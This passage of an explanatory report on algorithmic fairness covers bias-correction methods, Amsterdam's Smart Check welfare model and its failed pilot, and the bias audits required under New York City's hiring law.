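| Share with a problem after weighting | 48% | 48% |

A model does not fit the weighted cases any better by raising someone's score for a characteristic merely because non-Western nationals are more likely to have it. This is a good correction if the original gap came from how the city chose or judged cases, but the model loses useful information if the gap was real.

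A fairness constraint changes the goal of training instead of the data. Developers usually train a model to make as few errors as possible. They can add a penalty for a gap between groups, so that training minimises:

error rate + λ × gap

The number λ (lambda) sets how much accuracy the developers will give up for a smaller gap. Each model's score is its error rate plus λ times its gap, and a lower score is better. Suppose one model has a 10% error rate and a 20-point gap, and another has a 12% error rate and a 5-point gap. The first model scores better when λ is 0.1 (0.120 against 0.125), but the second scores better when λ is 0.2 (0.130 against 0.140). The developers cannot calculate which value of λ is right.

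Neither reweighting nor a fairness constraint requires the finished model to know anyone's group, which is the best reply to the charge that the model treats people differently. However, DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), a report by the UK technology department, warns that some people may interpret reweighting as positive discrimination because it actively favours disadvantaged groups. A constraint that holds on the training data may also fail on new applicants. pymetrics trained its hiring models under such a constraint, and some positions still showed adverse impact.

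### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested reweighting on a real system. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over from caseworkers in choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 inputs, such as a person's assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality, age or postcode. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year.

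In tests, the first model was biased against migrants. Lighthouse Reports obtained the results for each group from the city.

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the fourth. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data merited investigation (17.7% ÷ 43.9% gives the 40% who did not), compared with 47% of the Dutch applicants. Flags on non-Dutch applicants could therefore be right more often, even though honest non-Dutch applicants were much more likely to be flagged than honest Dutch applicants.

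The city chose to equalise the third measure, the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. Officials reasoned that needless investigations are the main harm, so every group should face them at the same rate. They rejected the fourth measure because they thought it focused too narrowly on efficiency.

A weakness of the chosen measure is that it divides by everyone in the group, including people who merited investigation. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of each group, an honest non-Dutch applicant would still have a 37% chance of being flagged (15 ÷ 40.3), compared with 28% for an honest Dutch applicant (15 ÷ 53.0).

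By the city's measure, the first model was 1.3 times as likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants as Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

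The data scientists then reweighted the training cases as described above, by Western and non-Western nationality. On the test data, the gap by nationality almost disappeared, but the gap between men and women remained. Full-time parents, a group the city had not examined, already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and Lighthouse found that this gap widened after the reweighting.

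### The pilot

In 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications. The bias returned in the other direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications with problems.

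The excess investigations probably arose because the model greatly overestimated how common problems were. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags. Lighthouse has no such explanation for the reversed bias.

Some of the reversal may be due to chance, but the published results include no confidence intervals to help judge this. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean 98 wrong flags against 80. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from 0.93 to 1.62, which includes 1, or no difference. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the interval would run from 1.06 to 1.40, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. Either way, the city had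 no evidence from real applications that the reweighted model was fair.

### Does a gain on one criterion always cost another?

Reducing bias by one definition can increase it by another. In Amsterdam, reweighting substantially widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong. Lighthouse says this trade-off always occurs, but that is mistaken, because the impossibility results leave room to narrow several gaps at once.

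Suppose a more accurate model scores 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, 600 of whom merit investigation, and 1,000 Dutch applicants, 470 of whom do. It flags 360 non-Dutch applicants correctly and 120 wrongly, and 290 Dutch applicants correctly and 110 wrongly.

| Gap between the groups | First Smart Check model | More accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 18.5 points | 8.0 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 9.2 points |
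| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 4.0 points | 1.0 point |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 6.3 points | 2.5 points |

Every gap shrinks even though the base rates stay the same. Such a model is mathematically possible, but it may be hard to build, and it may be impossible to build with Amsterdam's 15 inputs.

*Fairness vs Performance* (2026) describes the limit on what developers can achieve as a Pareto frontier, the set of decision rules that no other rule beats on both fairness and performance. Developers can improve both until their decision rule reaches the frontier, after which they have to give up some of one to get more of the other.

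An example in DSIT's report suggests some real systems can be made fairer without performing worse overall. King's College London tested a model for predicting cardiac arrest in hospital and found that it did worse for patients with short medical records, such as emergency admissions. The researchers redesigned how the model processes records, and its performance was then stable across records of different lengths. DSIT concludes that fairness and performance need not conflict. But its report gives no error rates from before and after the redesign, so readers cannot tell how large the improvement was.

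### Corrections that fail on later data

*Failing on Bias Mitigation* (Bo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a problem much like Amsterdam's in models that used British government data to predict crime rates in Bristol's wards. The models, which were built for research and have not been deployed, made larger errors in some kinds of ward, such as those with a high share of Chinese residents, than in others.

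The researchers tried four corrections. They duplicated cases from the smaller group, blended existing cases into new ones, added random noise to copied cases, and reweighted the data. They counted a correction as effective if it cut the gap in errors by more than 25%. When they trained the models on data from 2016 to 2021 and tested them on data from 2022, only three of the 64 reported results met this standard. When they mixed all the years and split the data at random, six of 64 did. Some corrections widened the gap. In one model, adding noise raised it for wards with many Chinese residents from 13.2 to 24.4 crimes per 1,000 people.

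Bo and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. Between 2016 and 2022, 58% of the inputs changed significantly. The pandemic reduced crime, the government changed who could get free school meals, and figures on race and religion came from a census held once a decade. Corrections of this kind depend on future data resembling the training data. Even the random split gave poor results, though, so changes over time cannot be the whole explanation.

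The study covers one city and measures how accurately a model predicts crime in an area, rather than how an official treats a person. Even so, developers should test a correction on cases from a later period than the ones they used to design it, a lesson that both the study and Smart Check support.

### A threshold for each group

An organisation that cannot retrain its model can still change the decision threshold. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) prove that setting a separate threshold for each group is the least costly way to equalise selection rates or false positive rates. They then estimate the cost using data on 3,377 defendants in Broward County.

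If a court used one threshold to detain the riskiest 30% of these defendants, it would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of White defendants. The table shows what happens if the court still detains 30% but has to meet a fairness requirement. "Low-risk" defendants are those whom the single threshold would have released.

| Requirement | Low-risk share of detainees | Rise in violent crime by released defendants |
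|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal selection rates among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 10% | 4% |

Other researchers found that making models fairer barely reduced their accuracy. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) studied four programmes with limited capacity: mental health outreach for people at risk of jail in Kansas, housing inspections in San Jose, support for students at risk of dropping out in El Salvador, and help for American teachers whose online fundraising might fail.

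Before adjustment, the models chosen in Kansas reached a 40% to 100% larger share of the White people who would return to jail than of the Black people who would. The researchers set a separate threshold for each group so that the programme would reach the same share of true cases in each, while keeping the number of places fixed. They chose the thresholds using data from one period and tested them on data from the next.

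The racial gap in Kansas almost closed. Precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four programmes. The result also held when the researchers varied the number of places, although the figures for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of the Kansas data, were less stable.

### Why the estimates of the cost differ

Part of the difference comes from how the two studies express the trade-off. Suppose 200 of 1,000 defendants would commit a violent crime, and the court detains 300 defendants, including 110 of those 200. The other 90 are free. A 9% rise in violent crime means about eight more offenders at large, so precision among detainees (the share who would commit a violent crime) falls from 36.7% to 34.0%. A drop of 2.7 points looks much smaller than a 9% rise, but it is still larger than the drop Rodolfa and colleagues found.

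The number of extra cases an organisation misses also depends on whom it swaps. Each swap raises that number, on average, by the difference in risk between the person it drops and the person it adds. In the example, the court swaps 51 high-risk defendants (17% of 300) for 51 low-risk ones and misses eight more offenders, so the average difference in risk is about 16 percentage points. If the people on either side of the cut-off had nearly the same risk, the court could make as many swaps and miss few extra offenders.

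Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that their swaps reduced accuracy little because there were so few places. The cut-off fell among high scores, where true cases were common just above and just below it, so only a small shift in each threshold was needed. They expect a greater loss of accuracy in programmes with more places, or where the model predicts much less well for one group. They offer this as a hypothesis and did not test it fully.

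The choice of fairness criterion probably also affects how many swaps are needed. When base rates differ, requiring equal selection rates forces more swaps than requiring a programme to reach the same share of true cases in each group, because the second criterion lets the programme give more places to a group with more need.

The two findings are therefore compatible. An agency with 500 places on an outreach programme has good reason to expect that correcting bias will make its decisions only slightly less effective, but a court that detains nearly a third of defendants does not. The court's estimate relies on arrest records, so it may overstate the loss if police are more likely to arrest Black people who offend. Both organisations can calculate the loss from their own past data before deciding whether to make the correction.

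### The legal problem with group thresholds

Setting a separate threshold for each group is the hardest correction to defend in court, although it is the easiest to justify statistically. In Britain, a separate threshold for one ethnic group would be direct discrimination, even if it were meant to remove a disparity. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex when hiring.

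US fair lending law limits how lenders can make risk scores more accurate. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online lender, found that loans to women were more profitable than loans to men, and that loans to Black borrowers were less profitable than loans to other groups. This suggests that women paid more than their risk justified and Black borrowers paid less. The lender could correct both errors by adding sex and race to its risk model, but the law prohibits that. The correction would also raise prices for Black borrowers, and many people would question whether that removes bias.

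### Adjusting a vendor's output

Organisations that buy a system often see only its scores, so adjusting those scores may be the only correction they can make. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works at a public college in Ontario. The college uses a vendor's software to flag new students who may not finish their programme, so that an adviser can contact them.

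The researchers could not experiment on the vendor's model. They built a similar one from 168,550 student records and treated it as if they could not open it. They then applied six published adjustments and tested them on 42,138 of the records. The table shows the share of struggling students whom the model failed to flag. (The paper counts from the other side and calls them false positives.)

| Adjustment | Women | Men | Domestic students | International students |
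|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1% | 40.6% | 43.8% | 56.3% |
| One new threshold for everyone | 60.9% | 45.0% | 49.9% | 56.4% |
| Recalculating scores within each group | 56.1% | 40.6% | 43.8% | 56.3% |
| Changing borderline predictions by group | 49.6% | 34.1% | 38.4% | 58.2% |
| Reversing predictions with a high estimated bias | 83.7% | 73.4% | 43.8% | 55.1% |
| Correcting predictions that seem to depend on the group | 56.1% | 40.6% | 43.8% | 77.3% |
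| Flagging about half of each group | 12.1% | 11.8% | 16.4% | 8.7% |

The fifth row is the clearest example of what McConvey and colleagues call fairness theatre, where a measure on the college's dashboard improves but the students' situation does not. The adjustment was meant to treat successful men and women alike. Before it, the model wrongly flagged 6.9% of successful men and 3.4% of successful women. Afterwards, it wrongly flagged almost nobody of either sex, because it flagged far fewer students. As a result, most of the struggling students of both sexes got no call from an adviser.

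The last adjustment identified most struggling students, but only by flagging about half of all students. At a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term.

Two of the adjustments also moved predictions for international students in the wrong direction. Both require one group to be labelled as disadvantaged, and the researchers' versions labelled the smaller group. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for 91.6% of them, compared with 75.6% of domestic students. The adjustments raised the international students' rate further. The paper describes this as favouring a group that was already better off, but predicting success for students who need help does not benefit them. In one case, the share of struggling international students whom the model missed rose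 from 56% to 77%.

The researchers reran both adjustments with domestic students as the disadvantaged group. One adjustment changed nothing. The other narrowed the gap in predicted success from about 16 points to 8.6, but missed more struggling domestic students than before.

These results are a good reason to check whom a published method helps before applying it. They are weaker evidence that adjusting a vendor's scores cannot work, because the researchers wrote their own versions of the methods and made their own assumption about group size. None of the six methods kept the number of flags fixed and set thresholds to reach the same share of struggling students in each group, the approach that worked for Rodolfa and colleagues.

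### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Two equally accurate models can still treat groups differently, because they make different mistakes. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and 50 of each are qualified.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified men recommended | 50 | 40 |
| Qualified women recommended | 30 | 40 |
| Unqualified people recommended | 0 | 0 |
| Mistakes | 20 | 20 |
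| Impact ratio | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Researchers call this model multiplicity. Training usually involves some randomness, such as the order of the cases, so a developer can produce many such models by training repeatedly. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a developer will rarely find the least discriminatory model, but with some effort can almost certainly find one less discriminatory than the first.

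In American law, this makes it easier for a claimant to show that a firm had a less discriminatory alternative. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) describes such an alternative as a decision process that would serve the firm's goals "equally well" with less disparate impact. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) points out that firms therefore have a reason to search for these alternatives before someone else does.

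Sceptics object that a search for a less discriminatory model could go on forever, since the next model might always be better. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule for stopping. The firm decides what a given reduction in disparity is worth, then keeps training models until the expected gain from one more is worth less than it costs to train. The method calculates an upper limit on that gain, which the firm could show to a court.

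The benefit of each extra model shrinks quickly because it has to beat the best so far. If the models are random draws, the 61st has a one in 61 chance of beating the previous 60. In the researchers' tests on credit and housing data, the gain from each extra model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than ten. Part of the best model's lead on the test data may also be luck, so a firm should check that model on new cases.

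This limit applies only to repeating the same training process. A firm that stops after training 60 models might still do better by changing the inputs or the label.

US authorities have also disagreed about how much a firm must spend. Hays and colleagues report that the federal housing department said in 2020 that firms need not accept "materially greater costs", then said in 2023 that some extra cost would not rule out an alternative. The new federal rule on disparate impact has added to the uncertainty for lenders. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, note that the rule does not settle whether the underlying statute prohibits disparate impact, and that courts have consistently held that it does.

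Lenders have the most experience of finding and reducing bias in their models. Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers. Many lenders begin by reviewing a model's inputs, and some sort them into a green list, a yellow list that needs more analysis, and a red list that no model may use. They reserve disparate impact tests for the models that affect customers most, such as those that approve or price loans. Lenders vary widely in how they search for less discriminatory models.

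The search has an advantage over group thresholds because everyone faces the same model and cut-off. A rejected applicant could still object that the firm chose the model for its effect on race. An equally accurate model that the firm discarded might also have accepted the applicant, which would be uncomfortable to explain. But some applicants could be in this position whichever model the firm picks, and reducing a disparity is a better reason for the choice than chance.

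### Instructing or editing a language model

A deployer can change a language model's prompt in minutes, without access to anything else. The evidence that this reduces bias is poor, since instructions not to discriminate failed once Karvonen and Marks added details of a real employer to the prompt.

Instructing a model to favour one group would be unlawful in many settings and could also worsen bias. In tests funded by DSIT, the consultancy Coefficient Systems had language models rank nearly identical CVs 200 times for each role. One model tended to favour women for a job in human resources and men for a job in software engineering. Telling it to be more generous to women would narrow the gap for the software job but widen the gap for the human resources job.

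The alternative, which Karvonen and Marks prefer, is to edit the model. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. Researchers compare these numbers for texts that differ only in the race or sex of the person described, identify the pattern that changes, and remove it whenever the model runs. This acts more directly than instructing the model to ignore race or sex. An employer needs access to the model's internal numbers to do this, so it can edit a model it has downloaded but not a commercial one it uses over the internet. Editing may also leave proxies in place, such as the neighbourhood figures in the mortgage tests.

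### Withdrawing the system

Amsterdam had used reweighting, bias tests, outside advice and a pilot, and its model still did not work. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve it. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

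When the city stopped using Smart Check, applicants went back to an unfair process. Caseworkers took over again, although the city's own tests had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told the reporters that choosing to stop also meant choosing to return to that process. Jiahao Chen, an ethical AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times, according to Pulitzer Center.

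This is a strong argument against assuming that withdrawing the model removes bias, but it does not justify keeping the model. The pilot subjected people to more investigations, and the model found problems no more reliably than caseworkers did, so the city had no benefit to weigh against the risk of discrimination. If it wanted more evidence, it could have kept scoring applications without acting on the scores, as it had in its earlier tests.

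Some critics had opposed Smart Check regardless of its results. In March 2022, the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that represents welfare recipients, asked the city to drop it. The council argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running every applicant through an algorithm was disproportionate. The city's best reply, which it could no longer make after the pilot, was that caseworkers already screened every application and a more accurate screen would mean fewer needless investigations.

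The Smart Check entry in the Dutch government's public register, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, was last changed in September 2025 and marks the tool as out of use. It still lists as advantages that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and chooses cases better than staff do. The pilot contradicted both claims, but another city consulting the entry before building a similar model would not learn this from it.

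## Who carries out audits, and do required audits work?

Amsterdam tested its own welfare model, and journalists then obtained and checked the results. Few systems get that much scrutiny. An audit's findings, and whether anyone acts on them, depend heavily on who the auditors are and what the organisation lets them see.

### Five kinds of auditor

| Auditor | Independence | Usual access | Power to force a change | Example |
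|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Low | Everything except what a vendor withholds | Depends on its managers | DWP's assessment of its advances model |
| Paid outside firm | Partial | Whatever the client agrees to | None beyond its opinion | The New York audit of pymetrics |
| Public audit office | High | Records of public bodies | Recommendations and publicity | Rotterdam's audit office |
| Regulator | High | Evidence it can legally demand | Orders and fines | The Dutch Data Protection Authority on the childcare benefits model |
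| Researchers and journalists | High | Published documents, queries and records requests | Publicity | Lighthouse Reports on Rotterdam |

An internal team usually knows the system best and can raise a problem before launch. DWP's analysts could link the model's referrals to what staff later decided, which outsiders cannot do. But DWP also chose the standard, the comparison groups and the figures to publish.

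A paid audit firm depends on its client, who sets the scope and can hire a different firm the next year. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) recommend compulsory disclosure of key findings for peer review, and formal evaluation of auditors. As Holstege and colleagues note, the law does not always require anyone to disclose an audit report, so a client may be able to keep a bad result private. Funding can also limit audits that are made public. The funding terms for Galdón-Clavell's audit in Barcelona restricted it to bias and fairness, which left possible privacy and governance problems for others to follow up.

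Regulators have the most power but do not always use it to examine data. *Access Denied* (2025), a study of the data auditors need, reports that data protection authorities may lack the resources for a statistical audit and typically investigate in other ways. Public audit offices have no commercial stake and can criticise their own government. New York's State Comptroller, who found fault with the city's use of AI, also reported in 2025 that the state had no effective AI governance framework for its agencies, according to Route Fifty. However, agencies can decline an audit office's recommendations.

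Researchers and journalists choose their own questions, but their audits depend on the information they can obtain. Lighthouse Reports got Rotterdam's training data only because the city disclosed it by accident.

### What each level of access shows

| What the auditor can see | What they can find out | What they still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | What the organisation says it built and tested | Whether the description is accurate |
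| Answers to queries | Whether changing a name or another input changes the output | How often such cases occur in practice |
| Decision records | Selection rates, and errors where someone knows the outcome | Whether the cause is the model, the label or the staff |
| The model and its training data | Which inputs and labels produce a disparity | How officials use the output |
| Staff | Who chose the label and threshold, and how officials treat the advice | Whether their accounts are accurate, unless records confirm them |

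Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that black-box access, the ability to send a system queries and read its answers, should be the minimum for any audit. Queries provide evidence about the actual system, work on any type of model and are easy to repeat.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that queries are useful but not enough. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so queries can reveal a failure but never rule one out. The results also depend on which inputs the auditor thinks of, and a developer who knows the test can change the model's answers to the test cases without fixing the underlying problem.

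Suppose auditors always test hiring software with names from a well-known list. The vendor could add a filter that deletes those names before the model scores a CV. The auditors would find no gap in scores, but the filter would not protect applicants whose names are not on the list. Anyone who could read the code would notice the filter.

Casper and colleagues recommend two further kinds of access. White-box access lets an auditor examine and retrain the model. For instance, if an auditor cannot work out an applicant's race from the model's internal numbers, that is stronger evidence that the model ignores race than tests with any number of paired CVs would provide. Outside-the-box access covers the code, training data, documentation and internal test results, which help auditors trace a problem to a decision someone made.

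Vendors worry that auditors will leak their trade secrets. Google told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They suggest letting auditors run tests remotely, without receiving a copy of the model, or work on the vendor's premises under confidentiality agreements, as financial auditors and nuclear inspectors do.

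Casper and colleagues focus mainly on powerful general-purpose models. For decision support, auditors may find good records more useful than the model's internal numbers, which would not show which claimants an official turned down. But *Access Denied* reports that auditors often get small samples, data with important inputs missing, or no data on individuals.

### What vendors tell public buyers

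Most public bodies buy their AI systems, so the first thing they see is usually a document written by the vendor. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public-sector organisations, has a standard form for vendors, the AI FactSheet, with 23 open questions about subjects such as training data and performance. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed forms from 1 to 3 on several topics, and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

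Vendors were best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 forms getting full marks. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest mark, for answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one forms contained no performance results, although 18 of those named a way of measuring performance. When vendors gave figures, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", buyers could not tell what the test had involved. No vendor reported a result on a publicly available dataset, so buyers could not compare products.

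Vendors had understandable reasons for saying so little. Records laws can make anything they send to an agency public, so competitors might read it. Many vendors build on another company's language model and do not know what data it was trained on. The coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable register, which encourages vendors to treat them as advertisements. Some buyers are happy with forms written that way. One city finance specialist wanted to know only how the product would solve the city's problem, not the technical details.

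Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the form is a good way to start a conversation with a vendor but a poor basis for judging quality. They worked with the coalition as volunteers and advise it not to certify products based on the form alone.

### What a purchase contract should secure

A buyer has the most leverage before signing, and a vendor will probably share more under a confidentiality clause than on a public form. Employment lawyers writing in Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) advise employers to require transparency, support for audits and notice of changes. To avoid the problems described in earlier sections, a contract would need to be more specific and give the buyer:

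- a trial on its own past cases before purchase, and the right to repeat it later
- a record of everyone the system scored or left out, with the score, date and version of the model
- the vendor's own bias tests, including the counts behind every rate
- notice of any change to the model, with time to test it again
- access to the code, training data and technical staff for an independent auditor
- a statement of what the vendor does not know about any other company's model inside the product
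- the right to suspend or end the contract if the vendor does not fix an unjustified disparity.

Barcelona Activa's vendor withheld its matching method even from the auditors, so a record of the people left out would have helped. A small town may lack the bargaining power to get all seven terms on its own, but members of a group like the GovAI Coalition could ask for them together.

### New York City's audit law

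In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021) applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. The law places no duties on the vendors that build most of these tools.

An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor must not have helped to build or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

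The city's rules define the tools narrowly. Software is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a software score and a recruiter's rating equal weight is therefore exempt, but would need an audit if it gave the score slightly more weight.

The required figures depend on what the tool does.

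| Type of tool | Rate for each group | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Selects or classifies people | Selection rate: share of the group that advances or gets a given classification | Group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate |
| Gives people a score | Scoring rate: share of the group scoring above the median of the whole sample | Group's scoring rate ÷ highest group's scoring rate |

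Auditors calculate these figures by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. They must also report the number of people left out because their group was unknown.

In one of the city's examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". Twelve of 16 Hispanic men (75%) score above the median, compared with three of 12 Asian women (25%), giving an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that result and still comply with Local Law 144, because the law sets no minimum ratio and does not require anyone to fix a disparity. Other discrimination laws would still apply.

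### What the required figures leave out

The audit does not have to cover age, disability or pregnancy, or test whether the tool picks people who can do the job. It can also miss a disparity in a group it does cover. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, and 140 of them are men, the selection rate is 6% for women and 14% for men, so the impact ratio at the employer's threshold is 0.43.

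An employer can rely on an audit that combines data from many employers only if that employer contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The pymetrics study showed that combined figures can look fair while many individual jobs show adverse impact. If there is too little real data, the auditor can use test data instead.

Auditors may also omit impact ratios for groups that make up less than 2% of the data, although they must still publish each group's size and rate. In another of the city's examples, a tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, giving a ratio of 0.79, but selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. A ratio that unstable is poor evidence of bias, but if auditors omit it every year, the smallest groups may never get a proper test. Combining several years of data would be better.

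### How many employers published an audit

By September 2023, Fleischer-Black had found published audit results from only five companies (*NYC AI Audit Law*). *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger search, in which 155 students looked at the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023. The students acted as if they were applying for jobs and spent up to half an hour on each site.

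| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in the city | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The study does not show that 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer with no published audit might have been breaking it, but might instead not use such software, or might have decided that its software fell outside the definition. It might also have emailed its notices to applicants, or put its audit where the students didn't find it. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Galdón-Clavell describes the 5% as a share of "covered employers", but nobody knows how many employers the law covers.

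The researchers also contacted the employers, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another had stopped using the software for jobs in New York City but still used it elsewhere.

Employers that did publish audits mostly had good results, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.80. (Wright and colleagues also give 96% as the share above 0.80, which does not match these counts.) Selective publication could explain the good results. In related interviews for *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024), people in the audit industry said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it.

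### What the published audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports from 31 organisations. At least one impact ratio was below 0.80 in 53% of the audits, always for a racial group or a combination of race and sex.

That finding is closer to Wright's than it looks, because it is based on a count of audits, while Wright and colleagues counted ratios. A full audit contains 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and 14 for combinations of the two. Wright and colleagues found that 2.3% of ratios were below 0.80. If each ratio independently had that chance of being below 0.80, about 41% of audits would include at least one.

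Audit quality was a bigger problem. In 54% of audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate, as the rules require. One audit used applicant scores from a random number generator, so its results don't show how the software treats real people. Several employers that used HireVue's software appeared to have posted the same underlying results. In 62% of audits, readers could not tell which job the tool was for.

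Missing data made even careful audits hard to interpret. For example, a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women has a ratio of 0.90. If another 50 applicants did not state their sex and all were women, the ratio would be 0.60 if the tool rejected them all and 1.27 if it advanced them all. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for every audit that reported how many people had no recorded group, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.80. They accept that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group, and when they assumed instead that these people had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

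Even a firm that sells software for these audits sees problems with the law. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) say that the law's data requirements, choice of groups and use of impact ratios all need attention.

### One audit in detail

Eightfold AI sells a model that rates how well candidates match a job, from zero to five stars in half-star steps. BABL AI, an auditing firm in Iowa, audited the model in March 2026 and passed it on disparate impact, governance and risk assessment. Eightfold AI's *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026) gives the figures for 2024 and 2025.

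| Group | Scoring rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 62.8% | 1.000 |
| Men | 60.5% | 0.962 |
| Hispanic candidates | 67.2% | 1.000 |
| Black candidates | 64.8% | 0.965 |
| White candidates | 64.8% | 0.964 |
| Asian candidates | 63.0% | 0.938 |
| Hispanic women | 70.5% | 1.000 |
| Asian women | 62.1% | 0.880 |

The page has more detail than many audits, including the number of people in each group. BABL AI also did more than the law requires by using meeting minutes, screenshots and interviews to check that Eightfold AI had made someone responsible for bias and that this person had done the work. BABL AI's method comes from *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam and colleagues, 2024), which argues that mathematical tests alone cannot capture the effects of bias.

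However, Eightfold AI ran the statistical tests itself. It says the auditor's fees were fixed and did not depend on the opinion, but it does not say who paid them. Eightfold most likely did, since the audit covers its own product.

About 75 million of the 99 million candidate records (76%) had no known gender, and 86 million of 101 million (85%) had no known race. The published ratios therefore cover less than a quarter of candidates.

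The scoring rates are also surprisingly high. About half of all candidates should score above the median, yet every group in the table has a rate above 60%. One reason may be that Eightfold AI counted people "at or above" the median, while the city's rule counts only those above it. With only 11 possible ratings, a large share of candidates may be exactly at the median. Alternatively, people who state their gender and race may get better scores than people who don't, which would make the audited candidates atypical. The published figures do not show which explanation is right.

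The page also combines results for all employers and jobs, and it has no results for higher cut-offs. An employer that contacts only candidates with four or more stars could not use it to check whether doing so disadvantages anyone.

### The State Comptroller's audit

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

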